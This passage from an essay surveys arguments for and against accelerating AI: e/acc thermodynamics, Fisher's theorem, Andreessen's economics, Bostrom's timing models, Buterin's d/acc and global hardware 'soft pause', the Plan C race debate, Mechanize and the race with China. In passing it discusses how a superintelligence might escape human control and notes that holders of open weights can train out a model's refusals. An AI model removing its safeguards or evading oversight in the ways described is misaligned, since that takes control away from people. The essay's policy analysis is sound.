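If energy use grew by 2% a year, humanity would reach Type I on the Kardashev scale in a little over 300 years. Someone could therefore want to climb the scale without expecting a decisive transition in their lifetime. Jezos and bayeslord describe the technocapital singularity as the "asymptotic limit" of adaptation, a point that the process approaches, but their thermodynamic argument doesn't establish how quickly.

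The scale has an obvious fault as a measure of progress, because it counts the energy people use and ignores what they get for it. If Extropic's chips save as much energy as Verdon hopes, they will lower humanity's score unless people respond by running vastly more AI. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares the mistake to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write.

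The founders seem to want something other than energy use. Early in their list, they say that matter turns free energy into entropy. Later, when they discuss the "will of the universe", they say that civilisation turns free energy into "utility". They never explain how they get from entropy, a physical quantity, to utility, a judgement about what is worth having.

### Fisher's theorem

Jezos and bayeslord turn to biology to argue that competition works better than central control. They cite the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fitness here means the rate at which a type of organism multiplies. According to the theorem, natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, counting only the differences that offspring reliably inherit. The founders infer that a society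 should keep its variance high and that regulation slows progress by making things more alike.

Take a population with two equally common types. One doesn't grow, and the other grows by 10% per generation, so the average is 5%. Each type is 5 percentage points from the average, and the variance is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. The theorem therefore predicts that average growth will rise by about 0.25 percentage points in a generation. Counting heads gives nearly the same answer. Out of 200 individuals, 100 stay 100 and the other 100 become 110, so the faster type now makes up 52.4% of the population and average growth is 5.24%. (The small difference arises because the simple form of the theorem treats growth as continuous.)

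After about 23 generations, the faster type makes up nine tenths of the population. The variance has fallen to 0.0009, and the average now rises by less than 0.1 percentage points per generation. Eventually only the faster type is left, and the improvement stops. So competition uses up the variance that the founders want to preserve, and something else has to supply more. In biology the source is mutation, and in an economy it might be new firms or sometimes a regulator who breaks up a monopoly.

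The theorem also describes only the effect of selection under constant conditions. Even as selection raises average fitness, a colder climate, a new predator or overcrowding by the successful type can lower it. This is a serious limitation because AI is likely to change the conditions in which everyone competes. Comparing the fitness of very different competitors is also doubtful. Perunov and colleagues remark that it is meaningless to ask whether whales or plankton are fitter in an ocean where they depend on each other, and the same is probably true of a state and a software company.

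Fitness also differs from welfare. When a more infectious strain of a virus spreads, the average fitness of the virus rises, but its hosts are worse off. Similarly, a company may grow because it makes better products or because it dumps its waste in a river. A rule against dumping changes which companies grow, but the theorem applies equally with or without the rule, so it gives no reason to prefer fewer rules.

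Finally, when a type fails in Fisher's model, it leaves fewer descendants and the other types continue reproducing. AI safety advocates worry about an experiment whose failure would harm everyone, including people who took no part in it. More variance makes such an experiment more likely, and the theorem has no term for that harm.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were correct at every scale, the moral conclusion wouldn't follow. As the philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, facts about what is the case don't by themselves settle what anyone ought to do, so anyone who argues from one to the other has to add a value. A reader commenting beneath the founders' text illustrated this with a doctor who could treat a patient's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that the patient's body should feed younger living things. The doctor may be right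 about how nitrogen moves through soil, but that is no reason to let the patient die.

The founders could add the value judgement that people should promote whatever nature makes likely. Hardly anyone believes this, since for most of history nature made it likely that children would die young. Or they could add that intelligence and civilisation are good and that more of them would be better. Many people would agree, including many AI safety advocates, but then the value judgement supports the conclusion and the thermodynamics only provides a forecast. The outcome it forecasts could also be bad. A mindless machine that filled the world with something worthless would capture plenty of free energy, and *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* notes that such a machine, rather than humanity, might be the best possible self-replicator.

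Some e/accs reply that the moral question is pointless because anyone who fights the universe will lose. This reply has the same problem as unconditional accelerationism, since an inevitable process needs no advocates. The essay on LessWrong compares the tendency with gravity. Someone who has fallen out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey it. If people have a choice about AI, the tendency can't be that strong.

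Verdon's better answer is to treat the tendency as a matter of odds. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically, and we can make it so". He also described pessimism as hyperstitious, meaning that people who expect decline help to bring it about. This position is consistent, since an outcome can be likely partly because people work for it. But it means he can no longer claim that resistance is futile, and people have to choose between speed and caution by comparing the likely results.

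In the same interview, Verdon said he had started the anonymous account to experiment with ideas from physics "applied to society and economies". The ideas are less open to criticism as experiments, since an analogy between a market and an organism can be useful without being a law of nature. But Verdon hasn't always presented them so modestly. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he, as Beff Jezos, told rivals who hope to build a god in the human image that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

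That statement comes from a persona, and many people who use the e/acc label have probably never thought about the Crooks relation. They are usually drawn to the practical part of the founders' case, that markets find good uses for a new technology better than regulators can and that delay is harmful. Economists have studied both claims, and whether they are true doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

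## What is the economic case for building AI faster?

Marc Andreessen made the economic case in two essays, neither of which relies on physics. His venture capital firm, a16z, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) extended the argument from AI to technology in general that October. Andreessen has a financial interest in the conclusion because a16z invests in AI companies, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

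### Growth, jobs and past alarms

Andreessen argues in the manifesto that economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits, so he concludes that lasting growth must come from technology. This is close to textbook economics, in which extra machines add less and less to output and only better methods keep incomes rising. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. The rest goes to everyone else, largely through lower prices, so Andreessen calls innovation in a market philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

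Nordhaus's estimate is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century. It doesn't show how evenly the other 98% is shared, and it leaves out harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. Nordhaus won a Nobel prize for work on climate change, where such harm is the central problem, and he favours a carbon tax. If innovators keep only 2% of the value they create, they will innovate too little without help, which is a better argument for subsidising research than for Andreessen's policy of removing rules.

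Andreessen argues in an essay for a16z that people have panicked about every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet. He concedes that many technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. Some alarms were right, such as the 1925 warning against putting lead in petrol by Alice Hamilton, a physician who studied industrial poisons. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades anyway, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. No list of past alarms can include one about human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to write it. Past alarms are therefore a reason to welcome most new technologies, but a poor guide to one that may be dangerous in a new way.

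Andreessen accuses pessimists about jobs of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He argues that when machines make something more cheaply, its price falls, customers spend the savings on other things, and people find work making those things. Workers with better machines also produce more, so employers compete for them and wages rise.

Earlier inventions had these effects, but people were still better than machines at most tasks, so displaced workers could find other jobs. If AI could do nearly any job for $1 an hour, new demand would still create work, but employers could give that work to AI too, and few would pay a person much more than $1 for the same output. In the manifesto, Andreessen appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. By that principle,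 people would still have work, but it might not pay enough to live on. He also argues that if AI replaced all labour, prices would fall almost to zero. People who owned shares or land would then do very well. Someone with only labour to sell would need prices to fall faster than wages, and housing might not get cheaper at all.

Andreessen isn't worried about inequality because he thinks the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone. His example is Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car and used the profits to develop cheaper models. But using a product doesn't give people a share of its profits. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues warn that a few companies in rich countries are collecting the gains from AI while poorer countries supply materials and insecure data work. They want a wealth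 tax and a universal basic income if AI replaces most labour. Andreessen rejects a basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

### Markets and regulators

Besides their thermodynamic argument, Jezos and bayeslord make a practical one against central control, which is that regulators use "low-order" models that cover the direct effect of a rule and perhaps one knock-on effect. For example, a licence for large AI models would directly reduce the number of untested models, but it might also drive small firms out of the market and send users to foreign products, and these effects would influence one another. They add that officials see only part of what is happening, and that information gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy. The founders think even total surveillance wouldn't help, since officials would still have to fit what they saw into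 a model people can understand. The founders would therefore let the free market find uses for a new technology.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against planned economies in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and soon out of date, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and no central office can collect it. Prices make collecting it unnecessary. If a tin mine fails, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Andreessen cites Hayek and adds that the centre "knows nothing".

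Hayek opposed having officials decide what everyone produces, but he accepted many other rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he allowed for bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours. He also noted that prices fail when a factory's smoke harms people who have no dealings with the factory, a harm economists call an external cost.

AI could have very large external costs. For example, a company worth $100 billion might consider a release with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It may go ahead if it expects to earn more than that. Competition gives the company another reason to release, because customers may leave if it waits.

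Hayek's point about local knowledge applies to some parts of AI better than others. Users generally know best what to do with a model, and an official who tried to approve every use would probably fail, as the founders predict. But before a release, most of the knowledge about what a powerful model can do is inside the company that built it, where an inspector can ask for it. The founders' argument that society is too chaotic for anyone to predict its response to a rule also weakens their own case, because the same unpredictability would mean nobody can be sure that society will use AI well without one.

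Nuclear power is probably the accelerationists' best example of harmful regulation. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence that it is safe. The principle came mainly from West German law on air pollution, though he says it was invented to stop nuclear power. Per unit of electricity, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution, so rules that made reactors too expensive to build have probably caused many deaths. However, deaths from coal smoke are themselves an externality, which markets had failed to correct for over a century before there were any reactors. The example shows that bad rules can do harm, but it gives little support for having no rules.

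The environmental objection to AI is also about external costs. O'Neill and colleagues point to the rebound effect, in which people respond to greater efficiency by consuming more. If a factory halves the material in each product but sells three times as many, it uses 50% more material. Andreessen answers that carbon emissions per person in the United States are lower than they were a century ago. Efficiency evidently outpaces growth in some cases and not in others. O'Neill and colleagues propose a cap on total resource use, which would prevent the rebound and still let companies compete.

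O'Neill and colleagues mainly argue that the alignment problem is economic as well as technical, because an AI built in an economy organized around endless growth would itself learn to pursue growth, possibly at the expense of humanity. This seems doubtful, because companies train models on text, tasks and people's ratings of their answers, and the goal of this training is not economic growth. More plausibly, competition for profit leads companies to spend less on safety than the public would want.

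### What does a year's delay cost?

In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder". A writer for Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. The open letter of March 2023 had asked for a pause only on the most powerful general systems, so work on specialised medical tools could have continued. Such a pause would lead to more deaths only if the general systems would have found or delivered cures that the specialised tools miss. Someone who expects AGI to take over most medical research will think this is likely, and can estimate how many lives would be lost.

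Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the number of deaths as 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year out of a population of 8.2 billion. Suppose AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived. Building it a year earlier would save 62 million people. If the hurry raised the probability of human extinction by p, the expected cost would be p times 8.2 billion lives. The two are equal when

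p = 62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76%

So a person who counts only people now alive should accept an added extinction risk of up to 0.76%, or about 1 in 130, to get AI a year sooner. The limit is much lower on other assumptions:

| Assumption | Highest acceptable added risk for one year's speed-up |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.76% |
| AI ends all deaths, but those it saves live only ten more years | 0.19% |
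| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.076% |
| AI ends all deaths, and the next 100 billion people count too | 0.057% |
| AI ends all deaths, and a million years of future births count too | 0.00005% |

The second row adjusts for age, since most people who die are old, while extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person. The last row assumes 130 million births a year, and its limit is about 1 in 2 million.

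Preventing a tenth of deaths would be comparable to curing well over half of all cancers worldwide. Bostrom expects AI systems just short of AGI to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most patients. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, faster discovery may mainly add to the number waiting.

Forecasts of the economic gains vary just as widely. O'Neill and colleagues report estimates from a few percent of GDP over a decade to explosive growth, largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. If the gain is 3%, a year's delay costs roughly 3% of one year's world output, or about $400 per person. American regulators value a life at over $10 million. At $10 million, a $400 loss is equivalent to a 0.004% risk of death.

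The argument from delay is therefore strong only for people who expect AI to transform medicine and the economy. Those who expect an ordinary technology may still want it soon, since they will also think the risk of extinction is negligible, but they would see a year's delay as a modest loss, not as murder. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) observed that supporters and opponents of a pause both believe AI is vastly powerful, while a third group, many of them academics, dismissed both sides as "AI hype".

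The claim that AI will bring enormous benefits but pose no serious danger is harder to defend. An AI that could end disease would have to be better at research than the whole medical profession, and the same ability would make it dangerous if it malfunctioned or someone misused it. Andreessen comes close to making this claim. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" in the manifesto, but in the earlier essay he describes it as a computer program like any other, which people own and control.

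### Bostrom in 2003 and in 2026

Bostrom has reached apparently opposite conclusions about delay, depending on whose lives he counts. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the enormous number of people who could live happily if humanity settled other star systems. Each year of delay in settling them means that some of these lives never happen. Bostrom still concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed, because a year's delay loses one year out of perhaps billions, while extinction loses all of them. On his figures, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

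In 2026 Bostrom asked what would be best for people who are already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life as long as

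(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% compares launching now with never launching, so it can't settle whether to launch now or next year. A patient might accept an operation with a 90% death rate if there were no alternative, and still wait a year for a better surgeon. To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that safety work lowers the initial risk p₀ at a steady rate r. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. The best time to wait is then

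t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Roughly, it is worth waiting while another year of safety work removes more risk than people face from dying of something else in that year. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
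| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Many of these delays are short, partly because Bostrom sets m₀ too high for the next few years. He takes 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match an average of 40 years left. But 170,000 deaths a day is only 0.76% a year, because most people now alive are fairly young and will die much later. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, putting 0.76% into the formula turns the delay of eight months into one of about eleven years. (The true answer is somewhat lower, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.)

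The length of the delay also depends on other assumptions. If people care 3% less about each year than about the one before it, the eight-month delay grows to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to zero.

For accelerationists who care about future generations, a better argument than the number of deaths per year is that AI might prevent other disasters that could end humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that background risk against the one-off risk of launching AI. Suppose other disasters have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year. Another year of safety work is then clearly worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, but not if it raises it from 99.90% to 99.95%. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that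 selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which suggests that the people who build AI may not choose the best launch date for everyone.

Some readers of the forum version objected to leaving out future generations. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another reader thought Bostrom's assumption was closer to how people behave, since they have fewer and fewer children and mostly argue about policies that affect the living. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend this as the correct moral view, only as one part of a more plausible one. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

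Bostrom's practical advice is only partly accelerationist. He would move quickly until AGI exists and then be ready to pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or it might never end. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, so a longer pause would need rivals to agree or governments to step in.

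## Which other groups want faster AI, and how do they differ?

Andreessen wants all technology to advance faster, and Bostrom would hurry AI only until AGI exists. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up some technologies and hold others back. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, also want faster AI. So do Americans who fear that China will build superintelligence first, and people, some of them socialists, who want everyone to have powerful AI before a few companies can monopolise it.

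### Buterin and defensive technology

Buterin (2023) answered Andreessen's manifesto a month later in *My techno-optimism*, and he agrees with much of it. He points out that life expectancy has risen so much since 1900 that the world wars look like brief dips on the chart. He thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious, and that delaying technology in general by even ten years would do enormous harm.

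He disagrees with Andreessen about whether profit alone will pick the right technologies, because people had to choose the direction of some past improvements. London's air became cleaner after the Great Smog of 1952 because people worked to clean it, and the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar power became cheap after governments and companies, concerned about the climate, paid for decades of research.

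Buterin would judge a technology by whether it makes it easier to attack people or to protect them. He thinks good defences also make free societies easier to sustain. For example, Switzerland can leave so much power to its cantons and referendums partly because its mountains are hard to invade. Secure computers give the police less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers, and vaccines that arrive quickly give governments less reason to restrict people's movements. He credits the idea to effective altruists, who call it differential technology development.

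He sorts defensive technologies into four kinds, two of which are physical, one large-scale and one microscopic. The large-scale kind includes Starlink, the satellite service that kept Ukraine online after Russia's invasion. It also includes anything that helps people live without long supply chains, because he expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than blast and radiation. The microscopic kind protects against disease, with air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and cheap tests. He imagines people everywhere being able to give themselves a new vaccine by nasal spray within a month of an outbreak.

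He divides digital defence into two kinds, according to whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They would agree if someone broke into a digital wallet, and he calls protection against that cyber defence. Another example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are. People agree much less about misinformation, so he calls tools against it info defence. These include Community Notes, the correction system on X, which shows a note only if users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

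Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds software flaws, for example, is useful to programmers who want to fix them and to thieves who want to exploit them. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin expects AI to help defenders through formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does exactly what its specification requires. The proof holds however clever the attacker is, but it covers only what the specification mentions, and it doesn't prevent an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

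### Can defence keep up with a superintelligence?

Smog and the ozone hole did damage for years before anyone dealt with them, but humanity survived the delay. It might not get a second chance to stop a hostile superintelligence. A superintelligence could also look for weaknesses nobody had thought to protect, so defenders would have to anticipate nearly all of them.

Buterin accepts much of this. He says AI might become the planet's dominant species, and after describing his four kinds of defence he admits that he hasn't yet dealt with superintelligence. He then considers letting one international body build it. In nine small polls on social media, he asked whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI for a decade or have everyone wait ten years for it. Most respondents chose to wait in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven. They were presumably his own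 followers, who tend to dislike central authority, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

The usual alternative is to have many competing AIs so that none can dominate. Buterin doubts the balance would last, because he has tried to maintain something like it in Ethereum. At one time over 70% of Ethereum's network relied on a single program, Prysm, and a bug in it could have disrupted the whole system. It took a deliberate campaign to bring that share below 45%. If AIs can improve themselves, the leading one might get far ahead before anyone could organise such a campaign.

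He proposes that people merge with AI, starting with tools that keep a person involved at each step, such as image editors in which the artist and the AI take turns. Brain-computer interfaces would come later, and eventually perhaps copies of human minds running on computers. He thinks people who stay outside the machines will end up as pets at best. But brain implants need surgery and long trials, and new AI models don't, so the superintelligence would probably come first unless something held it back.

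Buterin's follow-up a year later, *d/acc* (2025), proposed a way to do that. He would start with liability rules, which make people pay for the harm their AI causes. If those weren't enough, he would want a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware. According to Bitcoinist, the chips in the largest AI computers would stop working unless several international bodies signed a permit every week. By withholding their signatures, these bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so no country could exempt its own.

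If AI computing power triples every year, a cut of that size would return it to its level two to four years earlier. Researchers would keep the better methods they had found since then, so AI itself would be set back less. Buterin still calls d/acc a subspecies of e/acc, but d/acc now includes an off switch. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he and Verdon argued over whether anyone can or should steer AI.

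### The quarrel over Plan C

By late 2026, Buterin was arguing with people who were themselves worried about AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many AI safety advocates read, had criticised a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters want safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies, and safety-minded companies to stop, whatever their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander as arguing that the best outcome is Plan A, a worldwide pause, but that it probably won't happen. The world would then fall back on Plan C, which depends on how careful the leading companies are and will go worse if all the careful people have left.

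Under Plan C, as Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of their rivals as they can. When AI is about to become dangerous, they pause together and use their lead to make one system safe, which they release just before their rivals catch up. Buterin says this is the same in practice as the cruder demand that America should dominate AI, because under both, the good side should accelerate.

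He uses one of Alexander's own essays to argue against the plan. The essay distinguishes weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. He places a race for superintelligence in the second group, since every laboratory believes that it is the good one. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his practical objections that if several laboratories follow Plan C, each will see the others' progress as a threat, and that they have no enforceable arrangement for sharing the gains with the rest of the world.

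*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) includes Alexander's reply. He repeats that his first choice is a pause by everyone and his second is a pause among the careful companies. If both fail, he sees no more reason for the better side to surrender than for Ukraine to. Pace answers with the analogy of a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and to restore democracy afterwards. The government would have good reason to arrest the militia as well as the cartels.

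The analogies differ in whether the careful company adds to the danger, which affects whether it should join the race. Suppose a careless winner has a 40% chance of destroying humanity and a careful one has a 20% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 40%. If it joins and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 30%, and Alexander is right. But if joining makes both companies hurry, adding 15 percentage points to each risk, the average is 45%, and the careful company should have stayed out.

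A lead is also useful only if it is long enough to do safety work in. In the forum essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic as following a plan much like this one and expects its lead to be less than a month when it needs to use it. A month of safety work may well be better than none, but it is very little to gain from years of racing.

### Mechanize and the fixed path

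Buterin, Alexander and Pace all assume that people can choose how AI develops. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who left the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize in 2025, think people mostly can't. Mechanize builds simulated offices where AI models practise computer work and software grades the results. It aims to automate every job in the economy, and its founders estimate the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, roughly the world's total wages.

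They give their reasons in an essay, "The future of AI is already written" (2025), which argues that humanity is less like a captain steering a ship than a stream finding its way down a valley. They point to inventions that several people made independently at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France each worked out the same cheap way to make aluminium, and in the 1930s Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain separately developed jet engines. They also point out that the peoples of the Americas developed farming, cities and writing without contact with Europe or Asia.

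From this the founders conclude that a technology arrives once the things it depends on are in place and someone stands to gain from it. They also reject the hope, which Buterin shares, that developers could build AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. They argue that a machine that does the whole job is worth more than one that does half of it, so companies and countries that refuse to build it will lose to those that do. In their view, the only choice left is whether to hurry, and they would, because they expect full automation to make people vastly richer. When critics raised the loss of wages, Besiroglu replied that people also live on rents, dividends and welfare payments. Some people do now, but everyone could only if governments arranged it, and the essay plays down that sort of collective choice.

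Critics respond by citing technologies that societies have delayed or dropped. Katja Grace, the researcher who doubted that e/acc exists, collected examples in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022). American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend some recombinant DNA experiments until they had safety rules. Nobody is known to have cloned a human, although cloning other mammals has been possible since the 1990s.

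Mechanize could reply that few people stood to make a fortune from the technologies that were given up, or that something else would do nearly as well. On this view, nobody gave up anything like electricity. Nuclear power is the hardest case to explain this way, because it was valuable and it worked, yet its share of the world's electricity has fallen by about half since the 1990s. Other accelerationists blame regulation for the decline. If they are right, rules can hold back even a very useful technology for decades, and people have more control over technology than Mechanize claims.

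Simultaneous invention is also better evidence about the order of discoveries than about their pace. The case of Hall and Héroult shows that someone would have found the aluminium process in the 1880s even without one of them, but not what would have happened if governments had restricted the supply of electricity to everyone looking for it. Building the most capable AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which makes it easier to restrict than Hall's experiments, some of which he did in a woodshed. Even if full automation is certain in the long run, a ten-year delay could decide whether it arrives before or after anyone knows how to control it.

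### The race with China

Mechanize's founders see competition between countries as a reason why nobody can stop, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner sees competition with China as the reason to go fast. Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI until it fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published "Situational Awareness", an essay series of about 165 pages. He has since run an investment fund that bets on AI, so he now profits if his forecast is right.

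Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power used to train the best models grows about 3.2-fold each year, and that better methods add a similar gain. Together they give a tenfold gain each year and a ten-thousandfold gain in four years. He expects this to produce AI that can do AI research. Companies could then run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, who might make ten years of progress in methods in one year or less.

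In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost a few hundred soldiers and Iraq lost tens of thousands, which he attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that if AI compresses decades of research into a year or two, a lead of a year or two in AI could be just as decisive. So he wants the United States to build power stations and data centres at wartime speed, and to keep them out of dictatorships. He also wants laboratories to guard their secrets far more closely, because racing is pointless if the other side can steal the results.

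His position is very different from that of e/acc, whose supporters he considers unserious about AGI. He expects and wants the government to take charge of the work. He also values a lead partly because it gives the leader room to slow down. A country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could spend some months on alignment at the critical point. Plan C has the same structure, but with companies instead of countries.

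Others took up the argument in 2025. In January Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post to tell President Trump that America must win an AI war. The same month, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". He argued that if China could not buy millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead. By this argument, the United States could get ahead by slowing China, without speeding up its own AI development.

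Amodei has since moved further from a plain race. In November 2026 he published an essay whose title includes the phrase "We Must Pace the Frontier". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, quotes him as still rejecting a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower work, far longer than America's lead. He would pause soon to show China that the offer is serious, then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would continue as slowly as possible without losing.

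Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had made a more basic objection in "The Manhattan Trap" (2025). If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, China's leaders can see this as well as Aschenbrenner can, and they have strong reasons to steal it, race harder, or attack before it is finished. Wang came to share part of this view. In March 2025, two months after the advertisement, he wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They warned that a country that openly bids for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres.

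The race argument also depends heavily on a decisive transition. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, a country that is a year behind loses some income and military strength but can catch up. Only someone who expects the leader's advantage to become permanent has a reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe to be first.

### Open models and the left

People outside the leading companies, and outside the United States, have another fear, which is that others will have powerful AI and they will not. Buterin thinks it is natural for someone who expects AI to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution did to want it in everyone's hands and not under the control of a small group in one country, because in the nineteenth century much of the world faced industrialised opponents without industry of its own.

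Supporters of open models want developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and change the model, and nobody can take it back. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued for this in "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment" (2023). He warned that if the law allows only a few licensed companies to hold powerful models, those companies can use them without limits while everyone else gets a restricted version. He thought this would create the concentration of power that people ought to fear, and would leave fewer people able to study the models and defend against them.

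Buterin's sympathies are similar. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he sees published weights as a way to reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and to spread defensive tools. He is impatient with Americans who call Chinese laboratories "distillation attackers", a reference to training a model on another model's answers. He has also suggested physically splitting a model's weights between countries so that no organisation holds the full set. This might suit people who think open weights are too dangerous, since it would limit the owner's power without giving everyone the model.

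They worry about misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but someone who has the weights can train the refusal out. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta released several open models, answered in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" (2024) that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can hold off criminals because they own more chips. He may be right about criminals, but his argument depends on computing power staying unequal, which undercuts the hope that open models will make power equal. A company with a million chips can run ten thousand times as many copies of the same model as a university with a hundred.

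Socialists noticed this problem early. Srnicek and Williams, who wrote the accelerationist manifesto of 2013, demanded full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income in "Inventing the Future" (2015). Aaron Bastani's "Fully Automated Luxury Communism" (2019) adds that solar power, automation and gene editing could make the necessities of life almost free if private owners don't keep them artificially scarce. Yet in his 2020 essay "Data, Compute, Labour", Srnicek argued that the large AI companies owe their position at least as much to their computers and skilled staff as to their data. Publishing a model doesn't give others the computers or the staff. On this view, speed and openness help ordinary people only if the public also owns some of the computers or can tax their owners.

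Fast diffusion is most likely to prevent a monopoly if AI improves gradually. An open model that is six months behind the best closed one is then a good substitute for most purposes, and competition keeps prices low. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a six-month lead could be decisive, and the owner of the best model might no longer need customers. So open-model advocates have a stronger case if AI is closer to an ordinary technology, while rapid self-improvement would strengthen the case of those who want to beat China.

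| Position | What should speed up | Who should steer | Danger feared most |
|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc | AI, energy use and technology in general | Markets, with no central direction | Stagnation and central control |
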